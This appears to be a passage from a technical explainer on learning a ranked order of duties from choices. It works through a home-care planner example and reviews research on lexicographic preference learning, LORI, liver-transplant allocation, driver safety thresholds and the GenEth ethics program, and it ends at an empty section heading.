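An agency with few duties doesn't need to worry about any of this. A program can check all 120 rankings of five duties against every answer almost instantly. Ten duties have about 3.6 million rankings, which is still manageable, but 15 have about 1.3 trillion.

Moussa and Liu (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists*, extend exact search further with dynamic programming, a technique that solves small versions of a problem first and reuses the results. It works here because the answers that a duty decides depend on which duties rank above it, but not on the order of those duties. For each set of duties, the program therefore needs to remember only the best way of arranging that set at the top of the ranking. To extend a set by one duty, it adds that duty's misses among the answers on which all the duties already in the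 set tie. Applied to the coordinator's four answers, the method gives these results:

| Duties at the top | Fewest misses among the answers they decide | Best order |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | |
| Consent | 1 | |
| Punctuality | 3 | |
| Safety and consent | 1 | Either |
| Safety and punctuality | 2 | Safety first |
| Consent and punctuality | 2 | Consent first |
| All three | 1 | Punctuality last, the others in either order |

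For 15 duties, the table would have 32,767 rows, far fewer than the 1.3 trillion possible rankings. The number of rows still doubles with each added duty, so the method does not contradict the hardness result.

Moussa and Liu also tried a genetic algorithm. It starts with 100 random rankings, keeps the 50 that fit the most answers, shuffles those to create new ones, and repeats this for 100 generations. Their test used ten attributes with five values each. They generated between 1,000 and a million choices from a hidden ranking and reversed 15 per cent of them to imitate mistakes. They then fitted each method to 80 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest.

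Dynamic programming predicted the test choices most accurately, the genetic algorithm came within 1 per cent of it, and the greedy procedure came last. Since some of the test choices were reversed too, even the hidden ranking would have matched only about 85 per cent of them. Dynamic programming also ran faster than the genetic algorithm on every dataset. Even the smallest dataset had 800 choices for fitting, far more than most coordinators would answer, so the gaps could be quite different with 50 answers. But there seems to be little reason to use an approximate search for ten duties or fewer.

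The ranking with the fewest misses may not be the coordinator's own. Two rankings tie in the four-answer example, and with noisy answers a wrong ranking can easily have one or two fewer misses than the right one. The analyst should report every ranking with close to the minimum number of misses, and the answers each one misses.

Many misses may also mean that the coordinator doesn't follow a plain lexicographic rule. In a study of personal-computer choices, Kohli and Jedidi (2007, *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*) found that two-thirds of people used some kind of lexicographic rule, but only one in five used the standard one. Hüyük and colleagues use a more flexible model that allows for errors and for indifference to small differences.

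### Voting when many rankings fit

With few answers, the trouble is usually that too many rankings fit. Suppose the coordinator has given only answer 3, (+1, 0, −3). It shows that safety outranks punctuality and leaves three possible rankings:

- safety, consent, punctuality
- safety, punctuality, consent
- consent, safety, punctuality

Safety and consent both qualify for first place, and the greedy procedure picks one arbitrarily. Its prediction for a conflict between the two then depends on that pick.

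Yaman and colleagues instead let all the rankings that fit the answers vote on each new pair of options. Two of the three rankings put safety above consent, so the safer plan wins. Listing every ranking that fits is impractical with many attributes, so their program samples them. It builds each ranking from the top, choosing at random among the attributes that qualify. It stops once the partial ranking accounts for all the answers, then counts every possible way of completing it. Shorter partial rankings have more completions, so they get more votes.

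A simpler version keeps a single list in which several duties can share a place. To compare two plans, it takes a vote among the highest-placed duties on which the plans differ. All the duties start in first place. Whenever the vote fails to pick the plan that the coordinator chose, each duty that voted for the other plan moves down a place. With the first three answers, consent and punctuality drop to second place after answer 1, and punctuality drops to third after answer 2. The votes then agree with every answer, and the list matches the ranking that the greedy procedure found.

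Yaman and colleagues tested these methods on simulated choices with 15 attributes and no mistakes, using 2 to 20 choices for learning. Both kinds of voting predicted new choices better on average than the greedy procedure at every sample size. After two choices, the greedy procedure's worst picks predicted only about 30 per cent of new choices correctly, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. *Voting-based ensemble learning for partial lexicographic preference forests over combinatorial domains* (2019) reports a similar advantage for voting over preference trees, which let the ranking depend on the case, and finds that the choice of voting rule makes little difference.

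People can also reduce the number of possible rankings by sorting the duties into tiers before answering any questions. Ten duties have 3,628,800 rankings, but only 14,400 of them put a given five duties above the other five. Four tiers of three, two, three and two duties leave 144. In the simulations by Yaman and colleagues, tiers improved predictions considerably, especially when there were few choices to learn from, but the simulated tiers were always correct. If a coordinator puts a duty in the wrong tier, she rules out her own ranking, and her later answers can't correct the mistake.

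A majority vote can look like stronger evidence than it is. In the example with three rankings, the coordinator has never chosen between safety and consent. Safety wins by two votes to one only because it outranks punctuality, which makes it more likely to rank high overall if all rankings were equally likely at the start. That is a reasonable basis for recommending a film, but a poor one for overriding a client's refusal. Voting also needs at least one ranking that fits all the answers. If the answers are inconsistent, the analyst would have to hold the vote among the rankings that contradict the fewest of them.

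### Asserting only what every fitting ranking implies

Cautious inference judges one plan better than another only if it is better under every ranking that fits the answers. In the same example, it gives no verdict when safety conflicts with consent. But a plan that is better on safety and consent and worse on punctuality is better under all three rankings, so cautious inference selects it, even though nobody has asked about such a pair.

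Wilson and George show that the program can find this out without listing the rankings, by adding the opposite verdict to the answers and checking whether any ranking still fits. To test whether (+1, +1, −1) follows from (+1, 0, −3), it adds the row (−1, −1, +1). Every column then contains a minus sign, so the greedy procedure can't put any duty first, and the verdict is certain. To test (+1, −1, 0), it adds (−1, +1, 0). The procedure can now put consent first, safety second and punctuality last. This ranking fits both rows, so the answers don't settle the verdict.

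How often cautious inference gives a verdict depends on the answers so far. The figures below are for two plans drawn at random, with independent scores from 0 to 3, all equally likely. A complete tie counts as settled.

| Answers so far | Rankings that fit | Pairs with a certain verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 47% |
| Answer 3 | 3 | 65% |
| Answers 3 and 1 | 2 | 93% |
| Answers 3, 1 and 2 | 1 | 100% |

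The pairs without a verdict are all conflicts between duties whose order is still open.

The same caution makes sense for models other than rankings. Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions*, give an example with four items whose values add up. A person likes the fourth item best, then the third, the second and the first. The values 1, 2, 3 and 5 fit that order, and make the first and fourth items together beat the middle two by 6 to 5. The values 1, 3, 4 and 5 also fit, but make the same pair lose by 6 to 7. Choosing either set of values would mean inventing a preference. Gilbert and colleagues therefore predict only where all the simplest models that fit agree, because they consider it better to make no prediction than a wrong one, although they accept that a method which rarely predicts anything is of little use.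 They point out that methods that can withhold a prediction are common where safety is at stake, such as in medical diagnosis.

Cautious inference suits the planner better when a mistake could harm someone and a coordinator is available to decide the open cases. The agency can also use an open case to choose what to ask her next. Wilson and George describe how to find every option that is best under at least one ranking that fits the answers, and the planner could let her choose among those plans. A vote is more suitable when the program has to choose immediately and mistakes have minor consequences. A single best-fitting ranking is easiest to show to stakeholders, but the agency should mark which parts of the order the answers settle.

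Cautious inference protects against missing answers but not wrong ones. If the coordinator misread the plans in answer 2 and chose the more punctual one by mistake, the answers would still be consistent, and cautious inference would rank punctuality above consent with certainty. Contradictory answers are worse, because when no ranking fits, adding any further row leaves the answers inconsistent, so the test confirms every verdict and its opposite. A sensible repair is to require agreement only among the rankings with the fewest misses. With all four answers, those are safety > consent > punctuality and consent > safety > punctuality. They agree that punctuality comes last and disagree about the order of the other two duties, which is a fair summary of the coordinator's answers.

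### How the data needed grow with the number of duties

Schmitt and Martignon also worked out how the number of randomly drawn answers needed for good predictions grows with the number of attributes. They used the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of questions for which every possible pattern of answers fits some rule of the kind being learned. With three duties, one question might set safety against consent and another safety against punctuality. Each of the four possible patterns of answers fits some ranking. Three questions would have eight patterns, but there are only six rankings, so the VC dimension is 2.

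The VC dimension of lexicographic rules equals the number of attributes if the learner also has to find out which value of each attribute is better. If that is already known, as it is for the duties, the VC dimension is either the number of attributes or one less. The number of answers needed to come close to the best ranking's accuracy is proportional to the VC dimension, so an agency that goes from five duties to ten should expect to need about twice as many randomly drawn answers. This result holds for noisy answers too, but having enough answers doesn't make the best ranking easier to compute. The result also covers only the accuracy of predictions, not whether the order itself is right.

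### Learning from approved plans alone

*The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues, 2022) studies how to learn a ranking from records that show only what people chose, as an agency's files usually do. Its main example is online sales records. Because the records don't show which options people rejected, the goal is to find the ranking that places the chosen options as high as possible, on average, among all possible options.

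On the planner's scales, the weights 16, 4 and 1 put the 64 possible plans in order, so a plan drops 16 places in the list for each point lost on the top duty, 4 for each point on the middle duty and 1 for each point on the bottom duty. The average position of the approved plans is therefore best when the duties are ranked from smallest average shortfall to largest. Suppose approved plans fall short by an average of 0.2 points on safety, 0.9 on consent and 0.6 on punctuality. The ranking safety, punctuality, consent gives an average position of 7.5, while safety, consent, punctuality gives 8.4, so the method would pick the first ranking.

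Fargier and colleagues prove that sorting the attributes by a score of this kind gives the best single ranking, and that the computation is quick. This doesn't conflict with the hardness result for inconsistent answers, because the method minimises an average position instead of a number of misses. They also show that the number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes, but the bound is high. For three duties scored from 0 to 3, it takes over 100,000 approved plans to guarantee with 95 per cent confidence that the average position exceeds the best possible by at most 10 per cent of the list's length. Thirty duties would need only about a third more. Fargier and colleagues say the bound may be too pessimistic about the number of values per attribute.

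The method assumes that people choose an option more often the higher they rank it. Fargier and colleagues acknowledge that a buyer may settle for something else because her favourite is out of stock, or because she can't consider every option. At a home-care agency, if nearly every available plan is safe, approved plans will score well on safety even if the coordinator never thinks about safety. If the agency has too few carers to respect every refusal, approved plans will score badly on consent even if she ranks consent first. The ranking would then reflect how easy each duty is to meet, and a planner that followed it would give the lowest priority to the duties the agency finds hardest to keep.

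## Allowing for thresholds, noise and objectives nobody named

A coordinator who puts safety first may still ignore a slightly higher risk of a fall, and her threshold for doing so will vary from choice to choice. A strict ranking allows for neither. It treats any difference on the top duty as decisive, and if an analyst fits it by counting the choices it gets wrong, each one counts equally, whether the plans were nearly level or far apart. The analyst also needs a list of duties and a score for each. Hüyük and colleagues relax all of these assumptions with lexicographically-ordered reward inference (LORI). A reward is a number that measures how well an option does on one objective, and LORI estimates both the rewards and their order.

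### From differences to choice probabilities

Suppose a person compares options *a* and *b* on several ranked objectives. Write *d*ᵢ for how much better *a* is than *b* on objective *i*, which is a negative number if *a* is worse. Each objective has a threshold εᵢ, which is zero or more, and a noise parameter αᵢ. The model uses the logistic function, σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 1/2 at *t* = 0. On each objective the person reaches one of three verdicts, with these probabilities:

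- *a* is significantly better: *B*ᵢ = σ(αᵢ(*d*ᵢ − εᵢ))
- *a* is significantly worse: *W*ᵢ = σ(αᵢ(−*d*ᵢ − εᵢ))
- there is no significant difference: *N*ᵢ = 1 − *B*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ

She starts with the top objective and moves down only if she finds no significant difference. The probability that she prefers *a* is therefore

P(*a* over *b*) = *B*₁ + *N*₁*B*₂ + *N*₁*N*₂*B*₃ + …

with one term for each objective. Each term is the chance that all the higher objectives tie and this one favours *a*.

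Suppose plan E scores (2, 1, 2) on safety, consent and punctuality, and plan F scores (1, 3, 2). The coordinator's threshold is 1.5 points on safety and 0.5 on consent, and both noise parameters are 4. Plan E is one point safer, which is below the safety threshold.

| Duty | Difference in E's favour | E better | E worse | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | +1 | 0.119 | below 0.001 | 0.881 |
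| Consent | −2 | below 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

She prefers E with probability 0.12, and F with probability 0.881 × 0.998, or 0.88. If E scored 3 on safety, the difference would exceed the threshold and she would prefer E with probability 0.88. Improving F's consent score could not then lower that probability below 0.88, because *B*₁ doesn't depend on consent. When choices are noisy, strict priority therefore means that a gain on a lower duty can matter only in cases where the person finds no difference on the higher one.

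The threshold is the difference at which the person has an even chance of noticing that *a* is better. The noise parameter sets how sharply that chance changes around the threshold, and larger values mean less noise. At zero, every verdict is a coin toss. As the parameter grows, the person comes closer to applying the threshold exactly.

If a threshold is zero, *B*ᵢ and *W*ᵢ add up to exactly 1, so the person never finds a tie on that objective and the objectives below it never count. With a threshold of zero on the top objective, LORI becomes the ordinary logistic choice model, in which one reward explains every choice. To get the plain lexicographic rule from the formula, an analyst has to shrink the thresholds towards zero while making the noise vanish even faster, so that αᵢεᵢ still grows without limit.

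The probabilities for *a* and *b* add up to less than 1. The remainder, the product *N*₁*N*₂*N*₃ and so on, is the chance that no objective separates the options. It is tiny for plans E and F but can be large for two similar plans. Hüyük and colleagues break such ties at random in their simulations.

### Fitting the model to answers

The data are counts of how often people preferred each option to each other option. To judge a candidate set of rewards, thresholds and noise parameters, the analyst works out how probable it makes the observed answers. Maximum likelihood picks the values that make them most probable. In practice, that means choosing the values that make this sum as large as possible:

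Σ *n*(*a*, *b*) × log P(*a* over *b*),

where *n*(*a*, *b*) is the number of times people preferred *a* to *b*, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of options.

The size of a difference now matters. If the coordinator rejects a plan that is two points safer, the model above gives that answer a probability of 0.12, which subtracts about 2.1 from the sum. Rejecting a plan that is three points safer subtracts about 6.0. A method that counts misses would treat the two answers alike.

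The formula is smooth, so a computer can use gradient descent, changing all the values in small steps, each in the direction that improves the fit fastest. The order of the objectives needs no separate search, because any reward can end up in first place. But gradient descent can stop at values that no small change improves, even if a very different set would fit better, so it is sensible to run it from several starting points.

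Doubling a reward and its threshold while halving its noise parameter leaves every probability unchanged. Hüyük and colleagues therefore fix the noise parameters at 1 when they fit the model and let the scale of the rewards vary. An analyst can interpret a fitted threshold of 0.9 only after converting it into days, minutes or points.

The noise may come from one person's inconsistency or from disagreement among many people. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two, which is another reason to fit each person's answers separately.

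### Objectives without names

The greedy procedure, exact search and voting all start from attributes that somebody has listed and scored, and find only their order. LORI instead estimates each reward as a function of an option's recorded features. An agency could give it raw facts about each plan, such as minutes late, refusals ignored and how often the client has seen the carer before. The top-ranked reward it fits might then depend heavily on both ignored refusals and unfamiliar carers. That could mean the coordinators have a priority that nobody listed, perhaps the client's sense of control over who enters her home.

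The method returns unnamed numerical weights that someone still has to interpret, and two analysts could read the same weights as different duties. It also can't find an objective that depends on facts nobody recorded. In both healthcare examples, Hüyük and colleagues chose the features themselves and restricted the rewards to simple functions of them, so neither example shows the method finding an unforeseen objective in rich data.

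The analyst also has to choose how many objectives to fit. Hüyük and colleagues recommend a small number, since low-ranked objectives rarely affect a choice. They tested this on a simulated person with ten ranked objectives and 10,000 noisy choices. The error in the predicted choice probabilities fell steeply as the model grew from one objective to three, then more slowly up to seven, and adding the last three made no difference. A model with few objectives can therefore predict choices well, but it would leave out an agency's eighth duty even if the agency cares about it.

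### A simulated cancer treatment

The first of the two healthcare examples tests whether the method can improve on the decisions it learns from. A simulated course of chemotherapy has 20 steps, and at each step the clinician gives the drug or withholds it. The drug shrinks the tumour but lowers the patient's white blood cell count. The clinician's first objective is to keep the average count at five or above, and the second is to keep the tumour small. Any two courses that average five or more tie on the first objective, even if one has a higher average.

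Hüyük and colleagues generated 1,000 courses of treatment by clinicians who took the best action half the time and acted at random otherwise. A simulated expert then compared 1,000 pairs of courses according to the true ranking, with thresholds of 0.1 and a little noise. They fitted LORI with two objectives to these comparisons and compared it with two methods that learn a single reward. T-REX used the same comparisons, while Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning inferred the reward that best explained the clinicians' actions. They then used reinforcement learning to train a treatment policy on each method's rewards, and checked how often each policy's results were better than the clinicians' own according to the true ranking.

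| Source of the policy | Correct predictions of 1,000 new comparisons | How often its results beat the clinicians' |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, from the clinicians' actions | 88.1% | 65.6% |
| One reward, from the expert's comparisons | 89.1% | 65.7% |
| Two ranked rewards (LORI) | 92.4% | 71.5% |
| The true ranking | | 75.1% |

LORI did best among the methods that had to learn, but its results varied much more over the five repetitions, with a reported margin of plus or minus 2.7 percentage points on accuracy, compared with 0.6 for T-REX. Hüyük and colleagues describe its policy as comparable to the best possible one. In a direct comparison, however, the best policy won 62 per cent of the time, with a margin of 16 points, so five runs leave the size of the gap between them very uncertain.

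The simulation also favoured LORI in a way unrelated to ranking. LORI's rewards could level off at a ceiling, as the true first objective does at a count of five, whereas both single-reward methods had to use a plain weighted sum of tumour size and cell count. Part of the gap may come from this difference, so a fairer test would give T-REX a reward with a ceiling too.

When Hüyük and colleagues replaced the true ranking with a single weighted sum, LORI predicted 96.9 per cent of new comparisons correctly and T-REX 97.0 per cent. LORI's extra flexibility therefore barely reduced its accuracy when that flexibility wasn't needed. But a good fit from LORI is weak evidence that someone ranks their objectives, because LORI can also closely fit someone who weighs them. Distinguishing ranking from weighing takes specially designed questions.

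### Who gets a liver

The second example uses real decisions from US records of liver transplants. Hüyük and colleagues kept the patients who were on the waiting list during 2019 and had complete enough data, which left 4,070 patients and 3,942 donated livers. Each time a liver went to one patient, they recorded a preference for that patient over every other patient waiting, for a total of 2,450,718 preferences. Each liver contributes about 620 of these, all from a single allocation, so the evidence is closer to 4,000 decisions than to two and a half million.

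They described each possible match by need and benefit, both estimated with statistical survival models. Need is higher when the patient would survive fewer days without a transplant. Benefit is the number of extra days she would live with this particular liver. The two often conflict, because the sickest patient may not gain the most.

The single reward fitted by T-REX was

0.0086 × benefit + 0.0137 × need,

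so one day of need is worth about 1.6 days of benefit, at any distance. LORI gave two rewards:

1. 0.0001 × benefit + 0.0139 × need, with a threshold of 0.8944
2. 0.0562 × benefit + 0.0002 × need, with a threshold of 1.8830

The first reward depends almost entirely on need and the second almost entirely on benefit. Dividing each threshold by the main weight converts it into days, about 64 for need and 34 for benefit. Hüyük and colleagues report that benefit can make up for a difference in need of up to about 60 days at a nearly constant rate. Beyond that, the benefit required rises steeply, and above about 65 days no amount is enough. Under the single reward, 104 extra days of benefit would always offset 65 days of need.

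Hüyük and colleagues write that a need difference above 65 days guarantees the liver to the needier patient, but their fitted formula implies something weaker. At 65 days, the needier patient has only about an even chance of being preferred to a rival with a much larger benefit, and her chance doesn't reach 90 per cent until the difference is about 220 days. When two patients have equal need, noise still makes one of them count as needier 58 per cent of the time, so even a patient with an enormous advantage in benefit wins only about 71 per cent of such comparisons. "Cannot be outweighed" therefore means that, above the threshold, no amount of benefit can make the rival the more likely choice, though the needier patient may still not get the liver.

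That much noise is unsurprising in data from many hospitals with only two quantities per match, since everything else that affected an allocation counts as noise. Hüyük and colleagues compare what the two fitted models imply, but don't test which better predicts new allocations.

It is also unclear whose ranking this is. As Hüyük and colleagues explain, the US system offered each liver according to the MELD score, which measures how sick a patient is and ignores how much she would gain from a transplant. Clinicians could then refuse the offer and wait for a liver better suited to their patient. Hüyük and colleagues see this as support for the fitted order, and it does suggest that the method can recover a known priority. But the priority of need comes from the offering rule. Even if every clinician cared only about benefit, the records would still show need first, because clinicians could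 only accept or refuse livers that the rule had offered. The fitted ranking describes this two-stage procedure, and possibly nobody who took part in the procedure would endorse the ranking.

Home-care records could mislead in the same way if the agency's software lists urgent clients first and coordinators can only accept or reject the next visit on the list. A model fitted to the resulting schedules would rank urgency first, whatever the coordinators' own priorities were.

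### How thresholds create cycles

Thresholds can turn a ranking into a cycle, as the earlier example of three equally punctual plans showed. The example that Hüyük and colleagues give has two objectives, both with a threshold of 1, and three options:

- *x* = (−0.6, 2)
- *y* = (0, 0)
- *z* = (0.6, −2)

Without noise, *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z* on the second objective, because a difference of 0.6 on the first counts as a tie. But these differences add up to 1.2 between *x* and *z*, which is too large to count as a tie, so *z* beats *x* on the first objective.

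With noise, the preferences still form a cycle, but each is only more likely than its opposite. Hüyük and colleagues set both noise parameters to 1 and state that all three preferences have a probability above 0.5. Their formula gives 0.48 for each of the first two, against 0.42 for the opposite preference, and 0.55 for the third. In the first two comparisons, the remaining 0.10 is the probability that neither objective separates the options, and splitting it evenly raises 0.48 to 0.53. Their claim holds as stated when the noise parameters are about 1.2 or more.

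No single reward can produce such a cycle, whatever its threshold, because if *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z*, each by more than the threshold, then *x* beats *z* by more than twice the threshold. But a coordinator who ranks her duties and ignores small differences may give cyclic answers deliberately rather than through carelessness.

A cycle is a serious problem for a planner that keeps the better of two plans and compares it with the next. If it starts with *x* and *y*, it keeps *x* and then replaces it with *z*. If it starts with *y* and *z*, it ends with *x*, and if it starts with *z* and *x*, it ends with *y*. The chosen plan depends only on the order in which the program generates the options, and that order should not decide which carer a client gets.

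One way to avoid cycles is to sort the scores into bands before comparing them. If the agency groups lateness into ten-minute bands, any two plans in the same band tie on lateness, and applying the lexicographic rule to the bands never produces a cycle. But the edges of the bands are arbitrary, so delays of 9 and 11 minutes count as different while delays of 1 and 9 minutes count as the same. A threshold on differences probably describes people better, but bands are safer to build into a program.

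### Bands and must-haves in marketing research

Marketing researchers worked on these problems long before LORI, because they wanted to know which features of a product buyers refuse to trade away. In 2007, Kohli and Jedidi used bands of this kind in a rule they call "satisficing", or settling for what is good enough. A ranking with merged levels best fitted 28 of the 69 business students who rated laptops, twice as many as the standard rule, which counts every difference. Of those 28 students, 22 treated Dell and Compaq as equally good, and 13 treated a price of $1,999 as no better than $2,599.

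Kohli and Jedidi also studied a rule that ranks individual levels instead of whole attributes. One student used brand both before and after price, first putting every Dell above every other laptop, then looking at price, and only after that preferring Compaq to an unbranded machine.

The same rule suits a duty that takes strict priority in only part of its range, as McNaughton thought might be true of the duty not to kill an innocent child. The coordinator might first reject any plan that scores 0 on safety, then compare the rest on consent, and use the remaining differences in safety only to break ties. With scores written as (safety, consent), she would choose (1, 0) over (0, 3) but (1, 3) over (3, 1). Neither order of the two whole duties could explain both choices. An agency that finds many misses should try this rule before concluding that its coordinators have no ranking.

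Yee, Dahan and colleagues (2007), in *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference*, fitted rankings of individual features to 339 people's smartphone choices and to an older set of 201 people's computer ratings. Their dynamic program took under two seconds per person for 16 features. A feature could be a reason to accept a phone or to reject it. High price was the most common reason to reject, and a $499 price was among the first three considerations for about half of the smartphone respondents. A coordinator's ranking may similarly mix facts that rule a plan out with facts that recommend it.

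Both studies gave the computer a list of attributes, and both had enough answers to fit a separate rule for each person. With fewer answers per person, analysts can look for groups of people who seem to share a rule. Jedidi and Kohli did this with data from a television manufacturer, fitting one lexicographic rule to each group. For an agency with many coordinators who each have little time to answer questions, this is a reasonable compromise between fitting everyone separately and pooling all the answers.

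Marketing models can also put the noise in the order of the objectives. LORI keeps that order fixed and lets people vary in whether they notice a difference. In elimination by aspects, a choice model from the psychologist Amos Tversky, the order is random. The person picks a feature, with more important features more likely to be picked, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option is left. *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015) showed that this model follows from assuming random variation in how much each feature is worth to the person. Elimination by aspects may better describe a coordinator who thinks mostly of safety on one question and mostly of consent on the next.

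### Safety thresholds inferred from driving

A threshold can also be a level that is good enough, as five was for the white blood cell count. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, assumed that drivers put safety before progress, and used driving data to estimate the level of safety at which each driver starts to care about progress instead. Progress is closer to a task objective than to a duty, so the case resembles a planner that must make its plans safe enough before it maximises visits.

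Sarkar and colleagues treat each encounter on the road as a game, in which every combination of the drivers' actions has a safety score and a progress score between −1 and 1. An action's value is its safety score if that score is at or below the driver's threshold, and its progress score otherwise. The driver takes the action with the highest value.

In one of their examples, a driver wants to turn right while an oncoming car speeds up. Waiting scores 0.5 on safety and 0.1 on progress, and turning scores −0.9 and 1. The best action depends on the driver's threshold:

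| Driver's threshold | Worth of waiting | Worth of turning | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.9 | 0.1 (progress) | 1 (progress) | Turn |
| From −0.9 to just below 0.5 | 0.1 (progress) | −0.9 (safety) | Wait |
| 0.5 or above | 0.5 (safety) | −0.9 (safety) | Wait |

Sarkar and colleagues call a threshold rationalisable if it makes the driver's observed action the best one. If this driver waits, every threshold from −0.9 upwards is rationalisable, and if she turns, only those below −0.9 are. The best action can change only where the threshold crosses an action's safety score, so the program needs to test only one value between each pair of neighbouring scores.

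The result also depends on how the driver reasons about other people. Under a Nash equilibrium, each driver's action is the best reply to the other's, and the test uses the other driver's actual move. Sarkar and colleagues also tried two simpler models, in which a driver ignores what others are likely to do and compares actions only by their best possible outcomes or only by their worst.

They applied the tests to drone recordings of 1,667 encounters at a busy intersection, 2,441 at a roundabout and 288 at a pedestrian crossing. Under a Nash equilibrium model, some threshold explained the driver's action in 68 per cent of the intersection cases, 97 per cent of the roundabout cases and all of the crossing cases. Under the simpler models, the figures were between 57 and 72 per cent. A weighted sum of safety and progress could explain every action under every model.

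That perfect score is weak evidence that drivers weigh the two. Sarkar and colleagues estimated a separate weight for each driver from a single action, which made the test easy to pass, and they note that their method for the simpler models was only approximate. Finding out whether drivers use weights or thresholds would require watching the same driver in several situations.

The average threshold was near 0 in most conditions, while the estimated weights clustered towards the extremes, as if drivers cared almost entirely about safety or almost entirely about progress. Both patterns may partly come from how Sarkar and colleagues picked one value from a range. For thresholds, they plotted the midpoint, which is 0.05 for the driver who waits, because her range runs from −0.9 to 1. For weights, they picked the value that makes the chosen action look best. Any weight on safety from about 0.39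 to 1 explains why she waits, so they would pick 1, and if she turned they would pick 0.

The weights differed significantly between speed groups in 72 per cent of comparisons, and the thresholds in 42 per cent. Where they differed, faster drivers had lower weights on safety or lower thresholds. Sarkar and colleagues take the smaller figure as a sign that thresholds are more stable. That is plausible, but a wide range of possible thresholds would also make real differences harder to detect.

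They then trained a program to predict a driver's weight or threshold from her speed and the traffic situation, and used that to predict whether she would wait or go. These predictions beat a baseline that weighted safety and progress equally, under every model of reasoning they tried. Weights predicted better at the intersection and the roundabout, and thresholds did at the pedestrian crossing. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that thresholds suit situations in which drivers are especially cautious. If that is right, a coordinator might apply a firm minimum of safety to frail clients and trade safety against other things for everyone else.

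Their formula is flawed because it compares the safety score of one action directly with the progress score of another. Suppose the threshold is 0.6. An action with a safety score of 0.5 misses the threshold and gets a value of 0.5, while an action with a safety score of 0.7 and a progress score of 0.1 meets it and gets a value of only 0.1. The formula therefore picks the action that is not safe enough. If at least one plan meets the threshold, a planner meant to put safety first should discard every plan that does not, and compare visits only among the rest.

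## Rankings that depend on the case

Every method so far fits a single ranking of duties to all of a person's choices. This can fail in two ways. First, a person may accept a slight breach of a higher duty to avoid a grave breach of a lower one. For example, a coordinator who normally puts safety first may let a client's safety score drop from 3 to 2 if the alternative is to ignore her refusal outright. Second, the ranking may change with the circumstances. Whether safety or consent comes first may depend on whether the client can decide for herself.

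Thresholds and rankings of individual levels handle some differences in severity, but they don't account for who the client is. At least four representations let the order vary more freely: clauses learned from ethicists' verdicts, preference trees, priorities drawn from past decisions, and rulebooks for driving.

### Clauses learned from ethicists' verdicts

MedEthEx, the medical ethics adviser that Anderson, Anderson and Armen built in 2006, dealt with one type of dilemma and three duties: to benefit the patient, not to harm her and to respect her autonomy. Its designers fixed the duties and the range of scores in advance. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a successor that starts with neither. The program builds its list of duties in a dialogue with an ethicist, who enters one case at a time, names the features that matter and states which of two actions is better.

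Each action gets a whole-number score on each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The program turns each case into a row of differences, like the coordinator's answers. It then looks for a principle, which is a list of clauses that each set a minimum difference on one or more duties. An action counts as preferable if it meets every minimum in at least one clause.

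GenEth finds the clauses using inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover every positive example and no negative ones. The negative examples are the positive examples with the two actions swapped.

1. Start with a clause whose minimums are so low that every case meets it.
2. Raise the minimums until no swapped case meets the clause.
3. If the clause now misses some of the original cases, add another clause for those, and repeat until the clauses cover them all.

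Anderson and Anderson, in *GENETH*, an earlier paper on the program, tested it by having it rediscover the MedEthEx principle. A patient refuses her medicine when a reminder system prompts her, and the system has to decide whether to notify an overseer. The ethicist's first three cases give these differences in favour of the better action:

| What the medicine does | Better action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
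|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents harm | Notify | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Gives a small benefit | Do not notify | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Gives a considerable benefit | Notify | 0 | +4 | −2 |

At first the small benefit and the considerable benefit had the same score, so the last two cases contradicted each other. The program reported the contradiction, and the ethicist widened the scale for benefit.

The clause that covers the third case sets a minimum on benefit alone. Swapping the actions in the second case gives (0, +2, −2), which stands for notifying the overseer for the sake of a small benefit, and the clause must not accept that. A minimum of 1 or 2 would accept it. A minimum of 3 excludes it, while the third case still passes with +4. The full principle prefers an action that is

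- at least 1 better on harm, or
- at least 3 better on benefit, or
- at most 1 worse on harm, at most 3 worse on benefit and at most 1 worse on autonomy.

No fixed ranking fits the three cases, because autonomy outranks benefit in the second and benefit outranks autonomy in the third. But a weighted sum with weights of 2 on harm, 1 on benefit and 1.5 on autonomy fits all three, and the better action scores exactly 1 higher each time. Anderson and Anderson point to a proof in their 2006 work that fixed weights can't capture the relations between duties, but these three cases don't show it.

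Their driving example doesn't need weights. It has six cases about whether a car should take control from its driver, and GenEth covers them with five clauses. A fixed ranking that puts preventing harm to people first, then avoiding collisions, staying in lane, obeying the speed limit and respecting the driver's autonomy also fits all six. It handles some new cases better, too. One of the five clauses prefers any action that is at least 1 better on staying in lane, and another does the same for preventing harm. If the car has to leave its lane to avoid a person, each action beats the other under one of these clauses, so the program treats them as equally good. Anderson and Anderson regard verdicts on untested cases as provisional, and an ethicist who entered this case would make the program revise its clauses. Until then, the clauses leave a dangerous gap that the fixed ranking avoids.

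GenEth's developers evaluated it with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which compares a program's answers to dilemmas with those of ethicists. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, treatment decisions, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and most of them did on the other 11. They disagreed with it most often over whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment.

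One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions were cases the program had learned from, so only about 11 tested it on new ones. The test is good evidence that the ethicists broadly agreed about the training cases, but weak evidence that the clauses generalise.

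### Trees that choose the next duty

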